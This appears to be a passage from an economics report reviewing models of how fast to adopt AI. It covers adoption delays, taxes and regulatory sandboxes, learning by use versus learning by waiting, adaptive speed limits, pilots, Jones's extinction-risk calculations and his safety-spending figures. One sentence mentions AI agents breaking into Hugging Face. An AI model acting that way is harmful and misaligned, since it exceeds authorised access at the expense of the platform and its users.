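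The 2023 draft of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman) made a stronger claim than the published version that adoption should accelerate. The draft described the best adoption path as "gradual and convex", while the published abstract calls it "typically convex". The draft's formal result also reversed an inequality, making acceleration depend on the new technology having a large growth advantage. The draft's proof requires that advantage to be below a limit, which rises over time. The published version corrects the error.

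### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

The last two columns of the table show a more surprising result. If the technology improves at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, it is worth adopting in the safest sectors from year 9 instead of year 18. But from about year 22, fewer sectors should be using it than at the slower rate, and full adoption takes 59 years instead of 43.

Faster growth makes the new technology more attractive now but also makes being stuck with it worse, because the damage grows at the same rate. If damage starts at $1 a year, its present value is 1/(ρ − g_N), where ρ is the discount rate and g_N is the growth rate with the new technology. That is $71 at 2.6% growth and $500 at 3.8%. Faster growth also raises the present value of the technology's benefits, so a short delay gives up only a small part of it. As g_N approaches ρ, the best level of adoption at any date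 falls to zero.

The size of this effect depends on the very distant future. At 3.8% growth, half of the $500 comes from damage more than 340 years away. The calibration is also close to the model's limit, since the new technology's growth rate, g_N, must stay below the 4% discount rate, ρ, for the sums to be finite. Acemoglu and Lensman took their growth rates from a forecast that AI and other automation would add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year to US growth until 2040. The midpoint of that range would put g_N at 4.1%, above the limit.

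The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the year in which the last sector should adopt AI, calculated from the model.

| Change to the calibration | g_N = 2.6% | g_N = 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 59 |
| Initial belief in a disaster of 10% instead of 20% | 32 | 46 |
| 10% chance of being unable to switch back, instead of 50% | 22 | 34 |
| Discount rate of 5% instead of 4% | 36 | 32 |
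| Stuck sectors can switch back after 30 years | 29 | 19 |
| Damage stays fixed as the technology improves | 21 | 10 |

With faster growth, full adoption should come later in the first three rows and sooner in the last three. Raising the discount rate by only one percentage point is enough to reverse the result, as is assuming that a school system could abandon a harmful technology after 30 years rather than never. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth must reduce adoption after some date, but at a 5% discount rate that date comes only after every sector has adopted. Gradual adoption is still recommended in every row of the table, but the recommended time differs greatly between rows, with 10 years in one and 59 in another.

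Acemoglu and Lensman examine fixed damage in their appendix and find that in that case faster growth speeds adoption. But they argue that many of the dangers people associate with AI grow with its capabilities. That seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation, but it is less obvious for harms that depend mainly on how much people use a system, such as students practicing less.

The best delay also depends on the size of the damage. If damage is smaller than the new technology's output, a stuck sector still produces something of value and will eventually do better than it would have with the old technology. Faster growth then makes this happen sooner, which favors earlier adoption. This is why the published abstract limits the result to damages that are "large and proportional" to productivity, while the draft's abstract required only that they be proportional. Some delay is still worthwhile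 when damages are small. If the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it will be large lengthens the best delay, even when the expected damage is small.

### Firms that bear only part of the damage

The analysis so far assumes that a planner decides for everyone. In practice, firms decide, and much of the damage falls on other people. A firm that bears damage γ_i, which is less than the full damage δ_i, uses the same adoption condition with γ_i in place of δ_i, so it adopts too early.

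If the damage in a sector would be four times output but the firm would bear only half of it, the firm makes the same calculation as the sector in the earlier example and adopts in year 29. Society would do better if the firm waited until year 40. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, the firm's share of the damage shrinks as the total grows, so a firm bears three-fifths of the damage when the total is about 2.8 times output but less than half when it is five times. At 2.6% growth, 92% of sectors would then adopt by year 30, although only 29% should by then.

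Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that seriously harms democracy, so a sector where AI could do great social damage could be among the first to adopt it. The number of sectors using AI might therefore look right even if the wrong sectors had adopted it.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage a firm itself bears in a disaster is enough to make it switch back if it can. A firm that bore less might keep using the technology even though it was free to stop.

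### Taxes and sandboxes

A tax on using the new technology can correct a firm's decision if it equals the expected damage to everyone else:

τ_i = μλη(δ_i − γ_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

For the firm that bears half the damage, the tax in year 30 is $22.59 per $100 of old output. The firm's own expected loss is $17.90, so with the tax it faces a total cost of $40.49 for a gain of $19.72, and it waits. The tax should change over time, because improving technology raises the damage while growing confidence lowers the estimated chance of it. The tax eventually falls to zero if society learns faster than the technology improves (λ > g_N), as it does in the calibration.

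The right tax differs by sector, and a government may not know enough to set a rate for each. A single rate can achieve the same result only if the firms that bear more damage are also in the sectors where society suffers more, because a uniform tax delays adoption by every firm but can't change the order in which they adopt.

An invented example with two sectors shows the problem. Damage is twice output in the first sector, where the firm bears all of it, and four times output in the second, where the firm bears only a quarter. Under the calibration with 2.6% growth, the first sector should adopt in year 29 and the second in year 40. Without regulation, the second adopts first, in year 18. Any uniform tax high enough to delay the second sector until year 40 would also delay the first, because its firms are always more reluctant to adopt.

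Acemoglu and Lensman propose a *regulatory sandbox* for such cases. Sectors with social damage below a threshold can adopt at any time, while the rest must wait until a set date. In the two-sector example, banning the new technology in the second sector until year 40 produces exactly the right result. With many sectors, one threshold and one date can't achieve that, but some sandbox always does better than no regulation if every firm bears less than the full damage.

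A sandbox is most useful when private and social damages are poorly aligned across sectors. If sectors with higher private damages always have lower social damages, the best uniform tax keeps every sector out until a single date and then lets them all in. A sandbox can do the same by setting its threshold at the lowest damage, and may improve on the tax by admitting the safest sectors earlier. When sectors with higher private damages also have higher social damages, a uniform tax that changes over time is better than a sandbox because it can bring sectors in one after another. Combining a sandbox with a tax generally works better than using either alone.

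A sandbox requires the regulator to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable, since the European Union's proposed AI Act already singled out high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. They add that regulators should update such lists as the technology improves and society learns more.

Taxes have a further weakness if firms and regulators disagree about the risk. In the model, everyone shares the belief μ. Suppose instead that the firm that bears half the damage thinks a disaster is only a fifth as likely as the regulator does. In year 34 its gain is $22.63 and the correct tax is $19.13. It should also count $15.02 for its own expected loss but counts only $3.00, so it adopts about six years too early. The regulator could add the missing $12.02 to the tax, but only if it knew what the firm believed. Guerreiro, Rebelo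 and Teles (2026) make this the central objection to taxing AI in their preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They recommend that a regulator either allow a release or first require a test on a limited group of users and use the results to decide on wider release. They call this test a sandbox too, but it is meant to produce information, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox keeps dangerous sectors from adopting AI while information arrives by itself.

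### Does waiting teach anything?

The model's results depend mostly on the assumption that information arrives by itself. If the perceived probability of a disaster stayed at 20%, adoption would never rise above 70% of sectors at 2.6% growth, or 10% at 3.8% growth, however good the new technology became. A fall in that probability, more than a rise in productivity, eventually justifies full adoption.

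In this report's terms, the model has learning by waiting and no learning by use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), which allows for both, classifies it the same way. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity and defend it by saying that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for some dangers. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model can write exploits, and one country can learn from another's mistakes. But in the calibration at 2.6% growth, society learns for 18 years while no sector uses the technology at all, which is a much stronger assumption than learning without widespread use. The chatbot and agent failures described earlier mostly came to light because somebody was using the system.

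The disaster also arrives at the same rate however widely AI is adopted, so its probability is 20% on every path. The planner's choice of breadth affects only how much damage the disaster does. Delay helps because a disaster may come while few sectors are exposed. At 2.6% growth, about 60% of disasters would come before the first sector had adopted AI and would do no damage.

If harm could appear only through use, waiting would delay those disasters until after adoption began. The belief would also stay at 20% until somebody tried the technology, and under the same adoption condition even the safest sector would wait until year 37. A planner who understood this would have a reason to try the technology in a few sectors much sooner. Guerreiro and colleagues note that, in a model by Gans, learning through adoption can justify faster adoption when it is reversible. If use also made a disaster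 more likely, each new sector would add to the danger for all the others, which would be a reason to adopt more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman raise both possibilities and leave them for later work.

The model's planner is risk-neutral, counting a dollar of damage the same whether society is rich or ruined, so risk aversion does not cause the delay. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that risk aversion has a large effect when a disaster could threaten lives or most of an economy's output. For smaller disasters, the case for waiting depends mainly on whether sectors would be unable to switch back and whether society would learn about the danger in the meantime.

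## Adopting AI across an economy: the case for learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can learn about the danger by waiting, because information about it arrives whether or not anybody uses AI. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, considers the opposite assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), that a harm comes to light only when people use the technology. Under that assumption, a pause only postpones the discovery.

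### Gans's two-period model

A planner chooses the share of the economy that uses AI in a first period, x₁, and in a second period, x₂. Each unit of use brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and each unit of use then also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner values the second period at δ times the first. If the technology is harmful, the chance that anybody notices during the first period equals x₁, so use in half of the economy gives an even chance. If nobody notices, the probability of harm falls to

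μ(1 − x₁) / [μ(1 − x₁) + 1 − μ].

Starting from 20%, half adoption without any sign of harm lowers it to 11%. Full adoption settles the question.

Let the benefit be 1, the damage 5 and the discount factor 0.9. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the expected damage of 5μ, where μ is the chance of harm. This requires μ to be below 20%.

If the planner can abandon the technology once the harm is known, full adoption in the first period has an expected value of

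1 − 5μ + 0.9(1 − μ).

The last term is the second-period benefit, which the planner gets only if the technology proves harmless. The total is positive up to a 32% chance of harm. At 30%, the planner expects to lose 0.5 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second, so learning whether the technology is harmful is worth the expected first-period loss. Either full adoption or no adoption is always at least as good as partial adoption.

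If adoption is irreversible, every sector that adopts in the first period has to continue in the second. Discovering the harm then helps only the sectors that have stayed out. Provided the planner would go on to full adoption after a first period without bad news, the expected value is

(x₁ + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)·x₁(1 − x₁).

The first term is the value of the same plan without learning. The second is the value of learning, since a discovery has probability μx₁ and saves d − b in each of the remaining 1 − x₁ sectors. At a 20% chance of harm, the first term is zero and x₁(1 − x₁) is largest at one half, so half of the economy should adopt. Full adoption is best only up to an 11.6% chance of harm. Above that, the best share falls gradually to 41% at a 23.1% chance of harm, and then drops to zero.

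| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 15% | All | All | 73% | None |
| 20% | Breaks even | All | 50% | None |
| 22% | None | All | 44% | None |
| 30% | None | All | None | None |
| 35% | None | None | None | None |

The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period, calculated from the objective functions in Gans's January 2024 draft of the same title. Some thresholds printed in the draft do not follow from those functions. The printed formulas would put the limit at 46% for reversible adoption and 27% for irreversible adoption, while the objective functions give 32% and 23%. These slips do not affect the draft's main conclusions, which the published abstract repeats.

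The journal's plain-language summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, describes the result as reversing the precautionary argument. That description fits when adoption is reversible, because learning by use then never calls for slower adoption. When adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious but a pessimistic planner more willing to adopt. At a 15% chance of harm, the planner holds back about a quarter of the economy that would adopt at once if nothing could be learned. At 22%, the planner lets 44% of the economy adopt a technology that would not be worth using without the chance to learn.

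### What a laboratory can find out

For comparison, Gans considers "lab learning", a form of learning by waiting in which researchers discover a harm with probability λ during the first period, regardless of how many people use the technology. If adoption is reversible, lab learning does not affect the first-period decision, because the planner can adopt now and stop later, and adopting does not change the chance of discovery.

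If adoption is irreversible, laboratory learning favors delay. The table's last column shows the case where the laboratory finds half of all harms. In that case, immediate adoption is best only up to a 14.7% chance of harm. Between 14.7% and 33%, the planner should keep AI out of the economy for one period, then adopt it everywhere if the laboratory has found no harm.

If the chance of harm is 20% and adoption is irreversible, the best plan for learning by use puts half of the economy at risk and is worth 0.18. Waiting for a laboratory is worth 0.72λ, where λ is the share of harms the laboratory finds, so a laboratory that finds only a quarter of harms is just as good. If adoption is reversible, adopting everywhere is worth 0.72, the same as waiting for a perfect laboratory.

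Gans expects laboratory tests to work best when a product works the same way in testing and in use, as many drugs and building materials do. Such tests are less reliable when people change their behavior in response to the technology. For instance, AI might at first discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but later give them personal tutoring. A test that measured only the first effect could delay a technology that is beneficial overall. Conversely, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change people's behavior once millions use it.

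The model's results also depend on assuming that the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of the economy using the technology. Many harms should be much easier to notice than this implies. One per cent of ChatGPT's users is several million people, enough to reveal any common and recognizable fault.

Suppose instead that the chance of noticing a harm is 1 − exp(−50x₁), so that use in 2% of the economy would reveal it 63% of the time. At a 20% chance of harm, the best level of irreversible adoption in the first period drops from 50% to about 8%. This smaller trial would reveal a harm 98% of the time, and the plan's value would rise from 0.18 to 0.65. A trial would be worthwhile up to about a 60% chance of harm, instead of 23%.

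Learning by use is therefore an argument for some use, but not necessarily wide use. In the newspaper commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. This advice fits the second assumption better than the one in the formal model. It also fits the limited trials that Guerreiro and colleagues propose, as long as a trial lasts long enough for slow harms to appear.

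### How mitigation changes the value of learning

Governments can also prepare to reduce the damage if a harm appears. Gans suggests better social security for people who lose their jobs, tools against misinformation, and an archive of historical records with time stamps that a forger could not alter. Such measures lower the damage, d, so learning by use risks less harm, but it is also less useful because there is less harm to avoid.

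At a 20% chance of harm with reversible adoption, each unit of first-period use has an expected direct value of zero and a learning value of 0.72. If mitigation cuts the damage from 5 to 3, the direct value rises to 0.4 and the learning value falls to 0.36. The total rises slightly, from 0.72 to 0.76, so mitigation lowers only the adoption that learning motivates. Gans concludes in a draft that mitigation would lower the rate of adoption as a whole in this case.

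Mitigation and laboratory learning work better together. If adoption is irreversible and the laboratory finds half of all harms, the same cut in damage raises the highest acceptable chance of harm for immediate adoption from 14.7% to 25.6%.

A second paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), models two competing technologies, where using one reveals nothing about the other. Each has, say, a 20% chance of being harmful. If every sector uses the first and nobody finds a harm, the first is known to be safe, but the second still has a 20% chance of being harmful. If the sectors split evenly and nobody finds a harm in either, the chance for each falls to 11%.

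Developing diverse technologies gives society an alternative if one proves harmful. But Gans finds that it can be better to put more researchers on the leading technology, because their work can raise its benefits above even a confirmed harm. He also finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance, because firms then consider both the harm and its current probability. This advantage is weaker for very large harms, since a bankrupt firm cannot pay for the damage.

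### Failure rates that nobody knows

Gans's planner learns from a single conclusive sign of harm. In practice even a good system fails now and then, so one failure doesn't prove the system is bad. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies how long people should keep using such a system. It gives the example of Airbus, which went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after several incidents in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

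Each user chooses between an established system with a known cost and a new one that fails at rate λ₁ if it is flawed and at the lower rate λ₀ if it is sound. Use without failures makes everyone more optimistic. After K user-years without a failure, the odds that the new system is flawed are multiplied by exp(−(λ₁ − λ₀)K). Each failure multiplies those odds by λ₁/λ₀. The rule for failure-free use resembles the one in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, except that it depends on the amount of use instead of the passage of time.

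Suppose a flawed system fails 0.4 times a year per user, a sound one fails 0.1 times, and the chance that the system is flawed starts at 30%. A year without a failure lowers that chance to 24% with one user and to 2% with ten. A single failure raises it from 30% to 63%, and it then takes 4.6 user-years without another failure to bring it back to 30%. Users should keep using the system until the chance of a flaw rises above a cut-off, and then return to the established system.

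The cut-off has a simple formula when a sound system never fails, so that the first failure proves the system is flawed. Suppose the established system costs $1 million a year, and the new system has no costs except those of failures. If the new system is flawed, it fails once every five years on average, and each failure costs $10 million, which averages $2 million a year. A user who ignored the possibility of learning would therefore switch if the chance of a flaw was below 50%.

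But the user can switch back after the first failure. At a discount rate of 5%, staying with the established system forever costs $20 million in present value. If the new system is flawed, the first failure costs $10 million, and returning to the established system costs a further $20 million. Because the user bears these costs only when the failure happens, the $30 million total has an average present value of $24 million. The new system is therefore worth trying if the chance that it is flawed is below 20/24, or about 83%.

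A second user with the same choice makes trying it more valuable, because each learns from the other's failures. If the two acted together to minimize their total cost, they should both try the system up to a 90% chance of a flaw. If each looks after its own interest and they behave alike, the result is different:

| Chance of a flaw | What two self-interested users do | What would be best for both |
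|---|---|---|
| Below 64% | Both use the new system fully | Both use it fully |
| 64% to 86% | Both use it for only part of their work | Both use it fully |
| 86% to 90% | Neither uses it | Both use it fully |
| Above 90% | Neither uses it | Neither uses it |

Each user would rather let the other take the risk, so both experiment too little. They still go a little further than the 83% at which a single user would stop, because a period without failures encourages the other user to do more, which produces evidence that benefits both. Gans makes a similar point about countries, which can learn from each other's adoption and so have too little reason to go first.

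These users pay the full cost of their own failures. If a user paid only half, even a flawed system would cost it just $1 million a year, so it would never have a reason to go back. Firms can therefore test a new technology too little if others share the lessons, and use it too much if others bear the harm. A regulator would have to know which effect is larger before deciding whether to encourage or restrain adoption.

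### Quotas and speed limits

A regulator also knows less about a firm's systems than the firm does. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a firm that learns privately as it expands, while the regulator does not know what the firm might learn or how quickly. The paper recommends a hard quota, below which the firm can expand without paying tax on each further step. The firm may also have to pay a fixed fee to take part.

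Leaving each step untaxed keeps the firm responsive to bad news. The firm is more eager to expand than society is, so if it chooses to stop, society should want it to stop too. A tax could make the firm stop when society would prefer it to continue.

The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the firm is just confident enough to continue when society would want it to stop. Suppose each expansion is worth 1 to both the firm and society if the technology is safe. If the technology is dangerous, successive expansions cost society 9, 99 and 999, and the firm bears a thirtieth of each loss. A regulator might tax each expansion at 0.87, which would make the firm's first decision the one society would want.

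| Expansion | Firm expands if the chance of danger is below | Society would want it below | Society's expected result at the firm's limit, including the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | +0.87 |
| Second | 3.0% | 1% | −1.15 |
| Third | 0.38% | 0.1% | −1.92 |

If the firm's evidence keeps the chance of danger just below its limit, the firm becomes steadily more confident, but society loses more with each expansion. If the pattern continues, society loses about 2 with every later expansion, so the total loss grows without bound. A quota stops the expansions however confident the firm is.

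A fixed quota would eventually hold back a safe technology, so a regulator should adjust the quota as it learns. In their 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning both by use and by waiting. They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a maximum scale for each date that depends on what the regulator has learned by then. The limit never falls, because expansion is irreversible in their model. The regulator sets the limit by working out how it would expand the technology if it controlled deployment directly and had only its own information.

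Gans's numbers can illustrate such a limit. Take a 20% chance of harm, irreversible adoption, and a probability w that waiting alone reveals a harm during the first period. A harm that waiting does not reveal still has a chance x₁ of coming to light through use. The best first limit is then

(1 − 2w) / [2(1 − w)],

or zero if w is above one half.

| Chance that waiting alone reveals a harm | First limit on adoption |
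|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% or more | 0% |

The regulator raises the limit to 100% if nobody has found a harm by the second period, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A firm that already knew the technology was harmful, and would lose money on it, could stay below the limit from the start.

### In what sense the limit is robust

A policy is "robust" in this model if its worst result is at least as good as any other policy's worst result. To find the worst result, the regulator considers every way the firm might learn, assuming the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It can also consider every firm that gives gains at least as much weight relative to losses as society does. A robust policy is not necessarily the best on average, and a regulator that knew roughly what the firm would learn might do better with another.

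The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee more than the value of direct control. The firm may have no private information, in which case the regulator cannot do better than by controlling the technology directly. It then shows that the speed limit guarantees at least that value.

If the firm expands up to the limit, the result is the same as under direct control. If it expands more slowly, its restraint must be at least as good for society as for the firm, up to a fixed scaling factor. For example, suppose society would gain 4 from an expansion if it is safe and lose 10 if it is dangerous, and the firm gets all of the gain but bears half of the loss. At a 50% chance of danger, the firm would lose an expected 0.5 by expanding, so it holds back, which spares society an expected loss of 3.

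The firm might also hold back because it expects news soon and wants to keep the option of staying small. To cover this case, Koh and Sanguanmoo work backward from the last period, where no option remains. They show at each step that society values staying small at least as much as the firm does, on the same scale. Society is therefore never worse off on average when a firm chooses to go slower than the limit.

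They also show that, when there are finitely many possible scales, the speed limit is the only policy of this kind that a regulator would have no reason to replace later. This matters because a firm that expected a policy to change might expand early, or hold back, to influence the new one.

The regulator can set the limit without knowing what the firm knows or exactly how much harm the firm bears. But it must know how likely the technology is to be safe or dangerous, what the technology is worth to society at every scale in each case, and how its own information will improve with use and with time. It also has to measure the scale of deployment and enforce the limit. These requirements account for most of the difficulties in the earlier cases, and the theorem does not solve them. If the regulator underestimates the danger, the limit will be too high, and a firm without better information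 will expand to it.

The guarantee also fails for a firm that gains less from the technology than society does. Such a firm might hold back a security tool whose benefits go mostly to other people, and a limit can't make it deploy the tool more widely. With several firms, each could also stay below the limit to let the others test the technology, which is Keller and Rady's problem.

A speed limit has a further advantage if time lets people fix harms as well as discover them. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a dangerous technology can become safe, with fixes coming more slowly at larger scales. Going slowly is then worthwhile even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. They do not claim that AI already needs such limits. The June 2026 version of their paper came a month before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In it, they judged that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments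 had been premature, because people had since learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which had not caused significant harm.

### Pilots as options

A single firm faces a smaller version of the same choice, even when nobody outside it is at risk. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) compares deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting. Full deployment costs money the firm cannot recover, and the installed system gains only part of the benefit of later improvements in AI. Waiting and running a pilot both let the firm see next year's AI before it commits, but a pilot also builds skills that make a later deployment more valuable.

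In an invented example, a firm's yearly revenue from AI, in millions of dollars, is its skill times the quality of the AI. Both are 1 today, and next year the quality will be 1 or 3 with equal probability. Deployment costs $1.5 million, raises the firm's skill by 20% and captures a quarter of any improvement in the AI's quality. A pilot costs $100,000, earns nothing and raises skill by 30%. The firm discounts next year's money by 10%.

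| Assumption | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.85 million | $0.98 million | $0.68 million |
| More uncertainty: quality of 0.5 or 3.5 | $0.85 million | $1.27 million | $0.90 million |
| Faster progress: quality of 2 or 4 | $1.12 million | $2.06 million | $1.35 million |
| As above, but the system captures all improvements | $1.66 million | $0.98 million | $0.68 million |

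Uncertainty makes both the pilot and waiting more valuable because the firm can decline to deploy if AI disappoints. Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but it benefits immediate deployment least when the installed system will soon be out of date. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly find that faster growth can justify slower adoption, though in their model the reason is that damage grows with the technology. A firm that can easily replace the model inside its system has much less reason to delay.

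A pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, so in the first row it must cost less than $405,000. Those skills must also carry over to the full system. If the pilot raised skill by 20%, as deployment does, its value would fall to $0.845 million, slightly less than the value of deploying now. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, doesn't consider that the AI might do harm. A pilot that also revealed flaws would be worth more, but a small one would reveal only the common flaws, by the rule of three.

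### When to go fast and when to go slowly

The best speed depends mainly on whether failures show up without wide use and whether people can undo the deployment. The next table combines these two factors, using Gans's model with a 20% chance of harm. The second column covers the case where use in 2% of the economy reveals a harm 63% of the time.

| | Chance of noticing equals the share using AI | A small trial usually reveals the harm |
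|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Worth 0.72, with full adoption | Worth 0.72, with anything above about a tenth |
| Irreversible | Worth 0.18, with half adoption | Worth 0.65, with about 8% adoption |

Being able to undo a deployment adds 0.54 when only wide use reveals the harm, but just 0.07 when a small trial would reveal it. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a developer can first release the model as a service to a limited group and look for harms that show up at that scale.

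The hardest case is a technology that is difficult to abandon and whose harms appear only when many people use it. In this case it is worth devoting resources to making adoption more reversible, as Gans recommends. A country that introduces chatbots into its schools could keep some schools teaching without them. It could then compare the two groups of schools to see whether students with chatbots were learning less. If they were, the country would still have teachers who knew how to teach without chatbots.

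## How long to run a technology that could end everything

A country whose chatbots have harmed its students can still change course, but human extinction is a terminal failure, after which nobody can learn or repair anything. In the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones models how long people should run a technology that might cause extinction. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a revised version in 2024.

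### Forty years, four and a half years, or none

Suppose AI raises consumption per person by g = 10% a year but carries a δ = 1% yearly risk of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀·exp(gT), and humanity has survived with probability exp(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount every year. The planner chooses T to maximize

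exp(−δT) × u(c₀·exp(gT)),

where u(c) is the utility, or well-being, from consuming c a year, and being dead has a utility of zero.

Running AI for another year costs a fraction δ of everything the survivors have, which is δu(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g·c·u′(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life for an American today at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. The right side is 10, so people should start running AI and stop once they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

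In the basic model, the benefits and the hazard were constant, so there was never a reason to stop. In this model there is a reason, because each year of growth leaves survivors with more to lose and makes the next 10% increase less valuable to them.

The stopping date depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. Economists measure this by relative risk aversion, γ. If consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more dollar falls by about γ%. With γ = 1 (log utility) and today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life at consumption c is 6 + ln c. It reaches ten when c = exp(4), about 55 times today's consumption. That takes 40 years, and humanity survives them with probability exp(−0.4), or 67%.

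With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, and a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption. That value reaches ten when consumption has risen by only 57%, so the planner should stop after about 4.5 years, with a 96% chance of survival. The table extends the calculation to other yearly risks.

| Yearly risk | Log utility: best duration | Total risk | γ = 2: best duration | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
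| 0.1% | 940 years | 61% | 27 years | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 years | 50% | 11 years | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 years | 33% | 4.5 years | 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years | 10% | 11 months | 1.4% |
| 2% | None | 0% | None | 0% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is five, which is already less than the six years of consumption that a year of life is worth, so the planner should not start. Jones describes his risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", and the choice between them greatly changes the best duration. The value of six also affects it. In his 2025 paper, Jones puts consumption at $56,000 a person, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. With log utility, the best duration would then be about 55 years at a 1% risk, and about 5 years instead of none at 2%.

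### How fast extra consumption loses value

With γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better, so the planner would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it. Log utility has no ceiling, because each doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 however rich people already are. A long enough boom can therefore make up for almost any risk.

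This is also why a safer technology leads to a higher total risk in the log-utility columns. A lower yearly risk makes a longer boom worthwhile, and the extra years add more risk than the lower yearly rate removes. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk that the planner accepts rises toward 63%.

Jones finds log utility unappealing because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Much of the economics literature also uses values of γ above one. But even people with the same γ would disagree about when to stop. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want AI to run for 11.5 years, while someone who consumes twice the average would not want it to start. Choosing a single duration for everyone therefore involves judging whose gains and losses count most.

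### What longer lives change

AI might also cure diseases, which Jones examines in a second model. In this model, the whole extinction risk comes at once, when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adoption is worthwhile.

| What AI brings if it succeeds | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
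| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

For γ = 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite consumption does. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do, since each is another year to enjoy being alive. The model discounts future well-being by 2% a year, of which one percentage point is the death rate. Halving that rate lowers the discount to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of well-being worth a third more. A planner would accept a 25% risk of extinction for that, even with no gain in consumption.

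Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's model, lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

Part of that 91% comes from population growth, since births continue at the same rate while deaths fall. But even if the same number of people were born every year and lived twice as long, so that the population eventually stopped growing, a planner who counted everyone's years equally would still accept up to a 50% risk. Jones notes that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, and that many people consider extinction much worse.

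His model also has no option to wait while the technology becomes safer. Houlden's 2024 extension, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds that option and growth from sources other than AI. According to an August 2025 correction to the post, a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause is best.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

The value of reducing risk depends on what people would pay to avoid a small chance of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than the $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year.

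Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, converts this value into a share of GDP. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. One year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and each further year's GDP would halve what is left of that part. With γ = 2 and no weight on future generations, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

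The best share of GDP to spend falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP achieves only a fifth of the possible reduction in risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation. Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the initial risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the number of years before the danger. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of them.

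These shares are too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 calculation gets its result because it counts only one year of reduced consumption, although people give up the money in each of the ten years.

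Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. In the main case, the best spending at a 1% risk is then zero, and spending is worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. The 8.3% of GDP that Jones gives for a 0.5% risk is right for a 5% risk, and his 15.8% is right for a 10% risk. In most of his simulations, which use risks of up to 2%, the best spending would be zero.

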